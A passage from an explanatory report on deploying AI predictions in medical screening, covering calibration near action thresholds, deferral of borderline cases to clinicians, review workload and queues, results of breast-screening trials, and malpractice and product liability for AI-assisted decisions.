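If a missed cancer is as bad as 19 needless biopsies, booking everyone in the first group would avoid harm equal to 81 × 19 = 1,539 needless biopsies and cause 514. In the surgery group, it would avoid the equivalent of 171 and cause 156, and in the clip group it would avoid the equivalent of 152 and cause 154. An elevated rating is therefore a fairly clear reason to act for most women and a borderline prediction for the rest. The share with cancer was 5.5% after surgery and 4.9% with a clip, on either side of the 5% threshold, and with so few cancers the true rates could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%.

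The deferral band calculated earlier for the weaker reviewer ran from 3.4% to 7.2%. The first group, at 13.6%, is above that band, so a hospital with reviewers like her should book it automatically and defer the other two. Software that received only the word "elevated" would treat all three groups the same way.

Checking sensitivity would not have revealed the problem, because the elevated and intermediate ratings together included 90–92% of cancers in every group. Cancer was also about equally common in all three groups, but they differed in how often the software raised false alarms. Ambinder and colleagues show examples in which it had marked a clip or an old scar. An elevated rating leads at most to a recall, and further imaging would rule out many of these false alarms before anyone proposed a biopsy. The study also covers only one institution and one version of the software. Still,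 a hospital can easily address the problem by setting a separate rule for women who have had surgery or a biopsy, since that history is normally in their records.

### New scanners and old cut-offs

Equipment can also change what a score means. Kelly and colleagues had to reset the cut-offs of Google's software in London because they no longer suited its scores and too many women were being flagged. The software could still rank cases, scoring a breast with cancer higher than one without about 98% of the time on both the old and the new images.

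They had set those cut-offs on mammograms from around 2016, and the new mammograms dated from 2023 and early 2024. In the older data, the software flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of scanner and 6.3% of those imaged on the same manufacturer's previous model. Kelly and colleagues also found that human readers recalled women less often than they had in 2016, and that the share of women with cancer differed between the periods before and after the reset.

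Cancer outcomes were not available after two weeks, so the researchers used the recall rate as a stand-in for accuracy. They wanted the software's rate to be at most two percentage points above the first reader's. The reset achieved this at one service, but at the other the software still flagged about twice as many women as the first reader. Comparing recall rates can show that a cut-off is badly wrong, but a system could match the readers' rate and still flag the wrong women.

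Kelly and colleagues also report that the software's scores aren't perfectly calibrated as probabilities of disease, and suggest adding a separate calibration model. Without one, a hospital can use the scores to rank women or recall a chosen share of them, but can't compare a score with a 5% risk threshold for action.

### "Melanoma" as a precaution

Some products show a diagnosis but not the score behind it. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) studied DERM, which assesses photographs of skin lesions, during its first three months at a hospital trust in north-west England (*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*). Dermatologists there biopsied 318 lesions that had gone straight from the software to a clinic appointment. DERM had given the exact diagnosis for 28.6% of them, and the dermatologists for 61.6%.

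DERM's design partly explains its low figure. In a hypothetical example from Earnshaw and colleagues, the software rates a lesion as 95% likely to be a harmless mole and 5% likely to be a melanoma, but may still label it "melanoma" because missing a melanoma is so dangerous. A booking system that treated that label as a confident diagnosis would schedule surgery for a lesion that was very probably harmless. Each hospital can also adjust how cautious DERM is, so the same label can stand for different probabilities at different hospitals.

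These results cover only lesions that reached one specialist centre, and the accuracy figures cover only those that a dermatologist then chose to biopsy. This selection removed many obviously benign lesions, which helps explain why specificity was only 21%. Specificity would probably be higher if measured across all referrals.

A "benign" label can also be wrong. At this trust, a dermatologist checked the images before the software could discharge anyone. Of 311 lesions that had a suggested diagnosis and went through this check, 80 went on to a clinic and 35 of those to biopsy. Four that the software had classed as benign were cancers, though none was a melanoma. The true number may be higher, because nobody biopsied the 231 lesions that the reviewers discharged.

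### Unequal deferral

Deferring uncertain cases can help some patients much more than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets, including one of chest X-rays. The X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lung, which doctors often drain through a chest tube. A model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then confidently predicts "no fluid" for a patient who has fluid but no tube, and who may not have been treated yet. Because the prediction is confident, the software doesn't defer the case. As the models deferred more cases, average accuracy rose in all five datasets, but accuracy for the worst-served group often failed to rise and sometimes fell.

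Deferral also changes the mix of cases that reviewers see. In *Too Much of the Same* (August 2026), Pesenti, Teso and colleagues looked at diseases rather than groups of patients. They applied three deferral methods to chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about a tenth of all X-rays, they deferred 38–48% of those with a collapsed lung. If the tested X-rays had the same 3% rate, about 12–15% of the deferred ones would show a collapsed lung.

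Sending a doctor more of the sick patients changes the mix of cases, which may affect the doctor's judgement. Pesenti and colleagues had 226 members of the public sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. People classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies also fell when those were in the majority. The researchers suspect that after a long run of identical answers, people began to doubt themselves and switched when they shouldn't have.

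Radiologists reviewing a band of predictions in which 95% of lesions are benign might likewise start to flag healthy women. But studies of airport security and mammography have found that people tend to miss rare targets, so the radiologists might instead miss cancers. Sorting galaxies without training or feedback is very different from reading mammograms, so a hospital would have to measure which effect occurs among its own reviewers.

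Some groups of patients can also be overrepresented among the cases rated elevated. At Johns Hopkins, women with earlier surgery or a clip made up 21% of those screened but 35% of those rated elevated. If a hospital deferred every elevated case, these women would wait for review more often than others. Radiologists who repeatedly dismissed marked scars might also become too quick to dismiss a mark that could be a cancer.

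One remedy is to make deferral depend on how accurate the software is for each group. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, point out that earlier methods of this kind require information about which group a patient belongs to, which hospitals may not have. Their system trains a separate predictor for each group, then uses the image alone to set how much weight each predictor and the clinician receive. They report a better balance of accuracy, fairness and clinicians' workload, but they tested the system on public sets of medical images, not in a clinic.

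### Checks a hospital can make

Before a hospital lets software act on its scores, it can check the software's calibration near the action threshold on its own patients. For a 5% threshold, it could take past lesions scored between about 3% and 7% and count the cancers. If it found 10 cancers among 200 lesions, the true rate could be from about 3% to 9%. With 50 among 1,000, the range narrows to about 4–6.5%. The count must include lesions that nobody biopsied, with follow-up to show which became cancers, because doctors tend to biopsy the more suspicious ones. The hospital should repeat the check whenever it changes its scanners or updates the software.

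Measuring sensitivity by subgroup takes longer. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring it to within five percentage points takes 150–200 cancers found at screening in each subgroup, or roughly 10,000–15,000 examinations. The surgery group at Johns Hopkins had 21 cancers in seven months, so it would need more than four years to reach 150. Differences in the share of each group that the software flags would show within weeks. At Johns Hopkins, the share was 6.2% after surgery and 3.1% in women with neither surgery nor a clip. This gap is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the software is less accurate after surgery, because a group with more disease can also have a higher share flagged. In the meantime, the hospital could defer that group's cases to clinicians.

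The hospital also needs to audit a random sample of the cases the software did not defer, as Nash and colleagues suggest for chest X-rays. Otherwise, reviewers will see only deferred cases and miss the errors the software made with high confidence. At Johns Hopkins, 17 of the 14,984 women with a low rating had cancer, or about one in 880. A sample of 1,000 such examinations would contain about one cancer on average, and about a third of samples that size would contain none.

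Rereading the images would not find every cancer in the sample either. Radiologists had also read 8 of those 17 examinations as normal, and the cancers were found only later. The hospital therefore has to follow the women in its sample until their next screening and record any interval cancers. It could also sample more heavily from scores just below the deferral band, where wrong all-clears are probably more common, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling when it estimates the overall error rate.

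## Workload, delay and the capacity to review

Reviewing deferred cases and auditing cleared ones both take radiologists' time, which is scarce. Warren and colleagues put Britain's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 30% and cite a forecast of 40% by 2028. Software can free some of this time by taking over routine reading. Two breast-screening trials that published results in 2026 show how much. In one, a radiologist still read every examination, while in the other nobody read those the software classified as low-risk.

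### One reader for everyone, or none for most

In the Swedish MASAI trial, the software's scores determined which examinations got a second reader. According to Wang and colleagues, about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. That averages 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a 45% reduction, close to the 44% the trial reported. A programme that keeps one reader for every woman can reduce readings by at most half.

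In the AITIC trial in Spain, reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), software scored examinations from 1 to 10 and labelled those scoring 1 to 7 as normal. Under this strategy, two radiologists read only the rest, with AI support. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the software labelled 19,917 of 31,301 examinations as normal, so the strategy required 22,768 readings, compared with 62,602 for standard double reading. The researchers applied both strategies to every woman, so two radiologists still read the examinations that the software had labelled normal.

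| | MASAI | AITIC |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 105,934, each assigned to one method | 31,301, each assessed by both methods |
| Readers for low-risk examinations | One | None |
| Reading work | 44% lower | 63.6% lower |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4, against 5.0 | 7.3, against 6.3 |
| Women recalled | 2.2%, against 2.0% (first 80,033 women) | 5.5%, against 4.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55, against 1.76 | No comparison possible |

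The AI strategy in AITIC recalled 7 more women per 1,000 and found 1 more cancer per 1,000, so about six of the seven extra recalls were needless. If a missed cancer is as bad as 19 needless biopsies, as in the earlier examples, the extra recalls are justified unless a needless recall is more than three times as bad as a needless biopsy. But the strategy found 35% more carcinomas in situ and only 10% more invasive cancers, and some carcinomas in situ would never have harmed the woman. Finding one of those is worth much less than avoiding 19 needless biopsies. Sánchez notes that MASAI did not measure such overdiagnosis, or deaths from breast cancer.

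The limit set for AITIC was a 5% relative increase in recalls, and the actual increase was 14.8%, so the strategy failed that test. Almost all the extra cancers and recalls came from ordinary digital mammography, where the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers and recalled 13 more women per 1,000. Both rates stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin slices.

### What the two designs show about missed cancers

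*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports MASAI's final results. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes them as 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support, 82 against 93. That difference could be due to chance, since the results are compatible with anything from about 6 fewer interval cancers per 10,000 women to about 3 more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, and the upper limit of the estimate was 18% more, so MASAI passed its main test fairly narrowly.

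MASAI could make this comparison because each woman was screened with only one of the two methods. A cancer missed by that method stayed undiagnosed and could appear later as an interval cancer. In AITIC, doctors diagnosed cancers that either strategy detected, so any interval cancer had been missed by both strategies and counts equally against each.

In AITIC, the two strategies together found 252 cancers. Both found 174, only the AI strategy found 54, and only standard reading found 24. Of those 24, 11 were in examinations the software had closed, and radiologists had read the other 13 with AI support and passed them as normal. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), by the software's manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, compares 11 cancers missed with its product to 54 missed without it, but the like-for-like figures are 24 and 54.

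Eleven cancers among 19,917 closed examinations is about one in 1,800. Nine of the 11 were on tomosynthesis. Based on the workload figures for each type of imaging, that is about one in 1,000 closed tomosynthesis examinations and one in 5,400 closed mammograms. Closing tomosynthesis examinations unread may therefore be riskier. But radiologists can also see more on tomosynthesis, so the closed mammograms could contain just as many cancers that nobody was able to see.

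Norwegian data suggest how many cancers a closed group could contain. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports AI scores, also from 1 to 10, for 949 cancers found at screening and 305 interval cancers. Only 26 of the screen-detected cancers (3%) scored 7 or below, compared with 109 of the interval cancers (36%). A cut-off of 7 would therefore look very safe if judged only by the cancers radiologists had found. However, two radiologists had already judged the women with interval cancers normal, so human review of the low-scoring examinations would not have caught most of those 109.

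Someone read every low-risk examination in MASAI, so the trial cannot show what happens when nobody does. It also tested the software's scores and its marks together, so the benefit of the marks may have hidden some harm from removing the second reader. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team is running the software on the control group's examinations to compare the two methods at low and high scores. To test AITIC's strategy properly, researchers would have to leave one group's low-risk examinations unread and count the interval cancers.

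### The price of reading low-risk examinations

Double reading the closed examinations in AITIC took 39,834 readings and found 11 cancers that the AI strategy missed, or about 3,600 readings per cancer. At a minute per reading, that is about 60 hours of a radiologist's time per cancer. ScreenPoint Medical says that 91% of these cancers, which must be 10 of the 11, were spotted by only one of the two readers. A single reader would therefore have found about six of them on average, with half the readings.

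In 60 hours, a radiologist could instead carry out 240 of the fifteen-minute reviews described earlier. For women with a 5% risk of cancer, the stronger reviewer in the earlier example lowers the expected loss by the equivalent of 0.62 needless biopsies per case, not counting her time. Over 240 cases this comes to about 148 needless biopsies, which is equivalent to avoiding nearly eight missed cancers. The reviewer's accuracy is invented and the fifteen minutes is a guess, but reading the low-risk examinations would be a better use of her time only if these figures were badly wrong. This supports deferring borderline cases over reading everything, provided the hospital spends the saved hours on review.

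### Where the saved work reappears

Reading screening mammograms is a smaller part of radiologists' work than the trials' percentages suggest. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimated how radiologists at Norway's 16 breast centres spend their time. Reading took 6.5 full-time years in 2024, or 9% of their work. Replacing one of the two readers with software would save half of that. Discussing disputed cases took another 2.9 years, and assessing recalled women took 6.2.

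Hovda and colleagues allow one minute for a reading and 60 minutes to assess a woman who is recalled. Replacing one reader therefore saves one minute per woman screened, and the saving disappears if the recall rate rises by one woman in 60, or 1.7 percentage points. In their example, a rise from 3.2% to 5.5% adds 4.6 years of assessment work, more than the 3.3 years saved on reading.

Using the same times for AITIC, the AI strategy saved about 660 hours by avoiding 39,834 readings, but its roughly 220 extra recalls would take 220 hours to assess. The net saving would be about 440 hours, enough for some 1,800 fifteen-minute reviews. The net saving would be only about half as large if readings took 41 seconds, the average the Norwegian centres recorded. Neither estimate includes time for biopsies. Each of the 30 extra cancers needed one, and some of the women recalled needlessly would have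 had one too.

Recalls don't have to rise when screening adopts AI. Wang and colleagues report that they fell by about a fifth in Denmark and stayed level in Germany. But arbitration is likely to increase whenever software disagrees with a radiologist more often than a second radiologist did. This happened in the London study, where arbitrations rose by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other. Kelly and colleagues count one arbitration as five single readings. By that measure, halving the number of readings in London would have saved only about a third of the total reading time.

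Some examinations never get a decision from the software. In the GEMINI study in Aberdeen (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*), the software did not read 1,260 examinations, or 10.4% of those it received, because they fell outside its intended use. An IT error kept another 4,992 women's images from being sent. The software assessed about 63% of the women who could have taken part. Two radiologists still had to read the rest, so a department that had cut its staff to match the planned saving in workload would have fallen behind.

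GEMINI also shows that the saving depends on how many people do each extra review. In the study's main arrangement, which the researchers partly simulated, software replaced the second reader when it agreed with the first that a mammogram was normal. Senior readers then reviewed any case that only the software had flagged for recall. This cut the number of human readings by 31% if one person did each extra review, 25% with two and 19% with three.

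### When cases arrive faster than reviewers can see them

A department can also misjudge how many cases the software will send it. Chung, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, cite an earlier project by Friedewald and colleagues, who chose a cut-off that flagged 14% of women in old data but 29% in use. A department that had planned for 60 flagged cases a week would have received about 124.

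Suppose a hospital's software defers 120 cases a week and its radiologists can review 90, which takes 22.5 hours at fifteen minutes each. The queue grows by 30 cases a week, so after eight weeks 240 people are waiting. A patient who joins the queue then will wait about 2.7 weeks (240/90). After six months, the queue would be 780 and the wait almost nine weeks. The table shows how each possible response would affect the queue of 240.

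| Response | Effect on the queue | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Defer 90 cases a week | Stays at 240, with a wait of 2.7 weeks | Software decides 30 more cases a week |
| Defer 80 cases a week | Clears after 24 weeks | Software decides 40 more cases a week |
| Review the riskiest cases first | Keeps growing by 30 a week | Patients at lower risk may wait indefinitely |
| Add 7.5 hours of review a week | Stays at 240, with a wait of 2 weeks | Needs a radiologist with time to spare |
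| Act automatically after 2 weeks | Falls to 180, with a wait of 2 weeks | Software decides 30 more cases a week |

Each review now delays everyone behind it, which adds to the burden of review and, by the earlier calculation, narrows the deferral band. In GEMINI, for example, senior readers looked at 1,345 cases that only the software had flagged, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. At a stricter cut-off, they would have looked at 896, recalled 45 and found 10. The extra 449 reviews therefore led to one more cancer being found, compared with about one per 90 reviews among the first 896.

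A hospital that narrows the band of borderline scores has to choose which end to cut. Raising the lower limit makes the software close more cases, and lowering the upper limit makes it book more biopsies. Lowering the upper limit is safer because mistaken bookings are easier to catch than mistaken all-clears, but it uses more biopsy appointments.

Reviewing cases in order of risk finds cancers sooner without extra staff. Suppose the 120 weekly cases have an average cancer risk of 6%, with 7% for the riskiest 90 and 3% for the other 30. If radiologists review cases in order of arrival, about 14 of the 240 people waiting after eight weeks have cancer. If they review the riskiest first, about 7 do. Cancers tend to cluster at the top of such rankings. In a study described in AuntMinnie's *AI triage flags half of screen-detected cancers in top 2% of scans*, software placed half of the screen-detected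 cancers in the top 2% of examinations. But because riskier cases would keep arriving, radiologists would never reach some of the 7 people with cancer, so the hospital would also need a maximum wait.

Review also does not always help most in the riskiest cases. With the stronger reviewer from the earlier example, a review lowers the expected loss by 0.52 at a risk of 5%, but by only 0.33 at 10%, where biopsy is already the better choice. Booking a biopsy now for a woman at 10% risk could be better than making her wait for a reviewer who will probably recommend one.

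The extra staff time looks small in this example, since 30 reviews take 7.5 hours a week. But a trained reviewer has to supply those hours, and some Norwegian centres have posts for only one or two radiologists. Without more staff, the reviewers may speed up. They could clear 120 cases in the same 22.5 hours by spending about eleven minutes on each, and no queue would appear in the hospital's figures. In GEMINI's extra reviews, readers recalled 0.8% of women after looking for up to 30 seconds and 17% after one to two minutes. Suspicious cases take longer, so this doesn't prove that faster reviews are worse.

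### When nobody responds in time

A time limit on review needs a default for cases that nobody has reviewed when it expires. The system could book the biopsy or close the case, and either would be an automatic action because no clinician has looked at the case. Leaving the case in the queue doesn't avoid the problem, since the patient meanwhile goes without a biopsy, just as if someone had decided against one.

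In the example, the queue grows to 180 people after six weeks, and the wait reaches the two-week limit. From then on, 30 of every 120 deferred cases reach the limit without a review. A longer limit would postpone this, but a quarter of deferred cases would still reach it unreviewed. If the hospital told its patients that a clinician reviews all uncertain predictions, that would be false for one in four of those predictions.

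If the default is to book above the 5% threshold and close below it, the software does exactly what it would have done without a deferral band. A hospital with this default has adopted the third and most permissive view for a quarter of its borderline cases, probably without meaning to. It therefore needs the same evidence for the default as for any other automatic action, and it should record how often the default takes effect.

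A less risky default is to order a further test. In the earlier example, a scan cut the expected loss by 70%, not counting the scan's own harm. Ordering an ultrasound is still an automatic action, but a mistaken one leads to an unnecessary appointment rather than a biopsy or a missed cancer. The hospital would need enough ultrasound appointments, or the queue would just move to ultrasound.

### A faster route for the highest scores

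Chung and colleagues tested a middle course at a San Francisco hospital where 92% of patients have public insurance or none. Radiologists there normally read screening mammograms in batches after the women have left, and anyone with an abnormal result has to come back. The researchers used Mirai, a free model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer from her mammogram, to decide who should get a faster reading. They set the cut-off to flag the top 10% of one-year risk scores in the hospital's past mammograms.

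On one or two days a week, women flagged by Mirai could have their mammograms read immediately and any further imaging done the same day. The radiologists knew that Mirai had prioritized these women, but they did not see its scores or any marks on the images. They still decided who needed further imaging or a biopsy.

Mirai flagged 525 of the 4,145 women screened between December 2024 and June 2025, or 12.7%. Of the 115 flagged on fast-track days, 100 took part and 94 had an immediate reading. Radiologists recalled 31 of them and assessed 26 the same day. Thirteen women had biopsies, which found six cancers. The table compares their waits with those of flagged women on other days.

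| Median time from mammogram | Fast track | Flagged women on other days |
|---|---|---|
| To screening result | 13 minutes | 3.2 hours |
| To completed assessment | 1.3 hours | 35.5 days |
| To biopsy | 20 days | 59 days |
| To biopsy, for women with cancer | 5.6 days | 73.6 days |

Most of the time saved came from assessing women before they went home. On ordinary days a radiologist typically read a flagged mammogram within a few hours, but the woman then waited five weeks for an appointment. Biopsies still caused delays, since only two women had theirs on the same day. The last row covers only 6 women on the fast track and 10 on other days. The study was also not randomised, because the researchers chose the fast-track days based on when a coordinator was available.

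The cut-off worked because it matched the hospital's capacity. The hospital screens about 31 women a day and can usually fit in up to two unplanned assessments. Mirai would flag 12.7% of the women, or about four a day, and 31% of those flagged would be recalled, so one or two would need an assessment. Women outside the fast track waited no longer on those days than on others.

Patients can also drop out during long waits. Among flagged women recalled on ordinary days, 9 of 88 had no assessment on record, compared with 1 of 31 on the fast track, although a gap this small could be due to chance. Radiologists recalled 31% of the fast-track women, compared with 21.5% of flagged women on ordinary days. Chung and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have been readier to order more images because they knew the woman was at high risk and still in the building.

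Mirai did not flag 8 of the 25 cancers that screening found during the San Francisco study. A radiologist still read those eight women's mammograms in the ordinary way, so the low score only meant a longer wait, whereas in AITIC's strategy a low score could mean that nobody looked at the images. Six women who had joined the fast track also had to wait longer, four because staff were too busy to read their mammograms immediately and two because of the wait for an immediate reading. Radiologists read their mammograms later with the rest.

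This default is safe because the ordinary pathway has enough radiologists to read every mammogram. A hospital that had used software to cut its reading staff could not rely on it. The fast track doesn't reduce the number of readings. Radiologists told the researchers that it needed no extra staff, but a study coordinator approached the flagged women and gave them their results. A hospital that copied the scheme would need someone to do that.

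## Who is liable and what the law requires

A patient harmed by a decision about a borderline prediction may have a malpractice claim over how a clinician or hospital behaved, a product liability claim over a fault in the software, or both. Courts have decided so few cases about medical AI that much of what lawyers say about it is still prediction.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a malpractice claimant generally has to prove in the United States and Germany. The clinician must have owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, and the breach must have caused the injury. In both countries, the standard of care is roughly what a competent physician would have done in the circumstances. American juries usually decide this after hearing experts hired by each side, while German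 courts rely heavily on independent experts they appoint. The EU has no common malpractice law, so other member states have their own rules.

In an American product liability claim, the patient typically has to show that the software's defective design or inadequate warnings caused the injury. State courts have not settled whether software is a "product". If the FDA gave a device premarket approval, the Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) blocks most claims about its design and warnings. Most AI devices reach the market through a less demanding clearance process, which generally does not block such claims.

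The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. A patient must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it doesn't comply. They must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. Software on the market by that date stays under the 1985 directive, which has no such presumptions.

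### A clinician follows wrong advice

Suppose software recommends a biopsy because it gives a man's lung nodule a 30% chance of being cancer, when the true figure for patients like him is 3%. A radiologist approves the biopsy, which collapses his lung. To win a malpractice claim against her, he would have to prove that a competent radiologist would have rejected the recommendation, perhaps because an old scan showed that the nodule hadn't grown. The recommendation would be evidence in her favour, but it would not excuse her from using her own judgement.

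A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence. It may also be negligent itself if it never checked the software on its own patients or gave the radiologist only a minute per case. Many American radiologists are independent contractors, which makes it harder to hold the hospital liable for their negligence but doesn't affect its liability for its own.

The manufacturer will probably argue that the radiologist should have caught the mistake. In many American states, a manufacturer that adequately warns the physician has no separate duty to warn the patient. The argument is weaker in the EU, where the revised directive makes the manufacturer of a defective product fully liable to the patient even if someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. The manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital.

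### A clinician overrides correct advice

Suppose the software gives a woman's breast lesion a 12% risk of cancer, the radiologist judges it benign, and another doctor diagnoses cancer two years later. The woman must prove that a competent radiologist would have ordered a biopsy and that the delay made her worse off. Since the software was right, the likely defendants are the radiologist and the hospital.

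Radiologists already face this kind of claim more than most doctors. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases over 30 years, in which 71.3% of radiology claims involved diagnostic errors, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. Payments in radiology cases averaged about $344,000 between 2010 and 2025. An AI score gives the woman's lawyer new evidence in the form of a dated record that the hospital's own software rated the lesion suspicious.

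### How mock jurors judge the doctor

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how ordinary Americans judge doctors who follow or reject AI advice. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg), and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the doctor's choice harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. The analysis covered 1,356 people after exclusions, mostly for failed comprehension checks.

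Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German physicians. The physicians stood in for the experts German courts appoint. The table gives the average ratings, and higher numbers mean more reasonable.

| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
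| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Followed nonstandard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected nonstandard advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The published figure for German physicians in the third row is 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice. In the first experiment, participants rated following nonstandard AI advice as slightly more reasonable than rejecting it, and in the later ones the difference was too small to matter. Legal scholars had instead predicted that doctors who followed nonstandard advice would be most at risk of liability, because malpractice law traditionally favours customary care.

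Tacconelli and colleagues treat their American results as a successful replication because the pattern was the same. But the penalty for rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71. The two surveys recruited people differently, so the drop may not reflect a change in attitudes. Still, the 2020 figures alone are not enough for a doctor to judge how much to fear a lawsuit.

For a breast lesion with a 5% risk of cancer, biopsy is standard care in most clinics. If software recommends the biopsy and the radiologist cancels it, she has made the kind of choice that every group rated least reasonable. If the software recommends waiting, she would probably be judged about equally reasonable whether she agrees or orders the biopsy anyway. Applying ratings of a chemotherapy dose decision to a biopsy is a large extrapolation, though, and participants rated a short story without hearing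 any expert testimony.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested radiology cases directly, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied whether the story mentioned AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned its error rates. These are the results for the brain bleed:

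| What jurors were told | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, so the differences come entirely from what jurors knew about the AI. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI is always right, and that learning it makes mistakes makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it. A hospital that measures its software's error rates therefore also gains evidence to defend its radiologists.

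The same research group then tested whether the order in which the radiologist and the AI read a scan matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, published in March 2026, in which 282 mock jurors considered a case where a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% of jurors found that she had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. The share was 53% when she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

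The second reading takes time, and in the story it didn't help the patient, whose brain damage was the same either way. A hospital that adopts this order of work only to reduce its legal risk may succeed without making its patients safer.

### Why liability could lead to more biopsies

A radiologist worried about being sued may use a lower action threshold than is best for her patients. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said in the Penn State account, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He added that patients then face anxiety and further tests.

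The earlier formula for the threshold can show the size of the effect. Let L be the expected legal and professional cost to the radiologist of missing a cancer, in the same unit as U and M. If she gives it full weight, her threshold becomes

p > U / (U + M + L).

With U = 1, M = 19 and L = 10, the threshold falls from 5% to 1/30, or about 3.3%. If the software had recommended the biopsy, her chance of losing a lawsuit would rise from 50% to 75%, as in the brain-bleed experiment. L would then rise to 15, and the threshold would fall further, to about 2.9%. The values of L are invented, but they suggest that the fear of being sued at all can lower the threshold more than the added risk of losing after contradicting the software.

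A woman with a 3% risk would then have a biopsy when the software recommended it, although a repeat scan would be better for her. Biopsying 1,000 such women would mean 970 needless biopsies and avoid 30 missed cancers. Missing those cancers would be as bad as 570 needless biopsies, so the women as a group are worse off by the equivalent of 400 needless biopsies.

The threat of a lawsuit does not discourage needless procedures in the same way, because a woman whose breast biopsy was benign has seldom been harmed enough to make suing worthwhile. A lung biopsy can cause a collapsed lung, which is more serious, so legal pressure may favor the procedure less strongly there. Liability could also make radiologists too quick to agree when the AI finds nothing, since jurors were somewhat more lenient when the AI had also missed the problem.

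If reviewers can be sued for cancelling a biopsy but are protected when they approve one, they will cancel too few needless biopsies. The AMA wants legal protection for doctors who decline AI advice, which would lower L, but only if legislators enact it.

### Software acts without review

When a system books an unnecessary biopsy, a clinician normally sees the patient before the procedure. If she carelessly goes ahead, she can be sued much as if she had followed wrong advice. If the system instead wrongly closes a case, nobody has made a decision about that patient that a court could compare with what a competent physician would have done.

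The patient could still sue the hospital for using the system carelessly, for example by choosing an unsafe threshold, never checking the calibration, or ignoring signs that the software was missing cancers. Some legal scholars would go further and hold hospitals liable for software as they are for employees, but courts have not established such a rule.

Suing the manufacturer is difficult when the prediction was borderline. Suppose the software gave a woman a 4% risk of cancer and closed her case because the threshold was 5%. Even if its scores are perfectly calibrated, one in 25 women with that score has cancer, so her cancer doesn't show that the software is defective. She would need evidence about other patients, for example that 12% of women with earlier breast surgery and the same score had cancer. Few patients could get this evidence without the disclosure rules in the revised EU directive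 or the equivalent procedures in American courts.

The AMA's policy, which does not bind courts, is meant to fill this gap. It calls on makers of autonomous systems to accept liability for misdiagnosis, through measures such as liability insurance and their contracts with users. If a party requires the use of an AI system and this prevents others from limiting the harm, the policy would make that party liable.

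At least one manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics, has said that it takes responsibility for the diagnoses made by its retinal screening system, IDx-DR, and carries malpractice insurance. This arrangement suits a product that makes a single decision about a well-defined group of patients. It would be harder to apply to a biopsy system whose threshold each hospital sets, because the hospital's choice of threshold might have caused a missed cancer.

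Making manufacturers liable would give them a strong reason to improve calibration. But a company that pays for missed cancers and not for needless biopsies has the same incentive as a radiologist worried about missing a cancer, and may set its cut-off too low. It could also widen the deferral band, so that a clinician makes the difficult decisions and becomes the likely defendant. If liability depends on whether software is autonomous, companies have a reason to sell it as an assistant, even when hospitals leave the reviewer almost nothing to do.

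### Review comes too late

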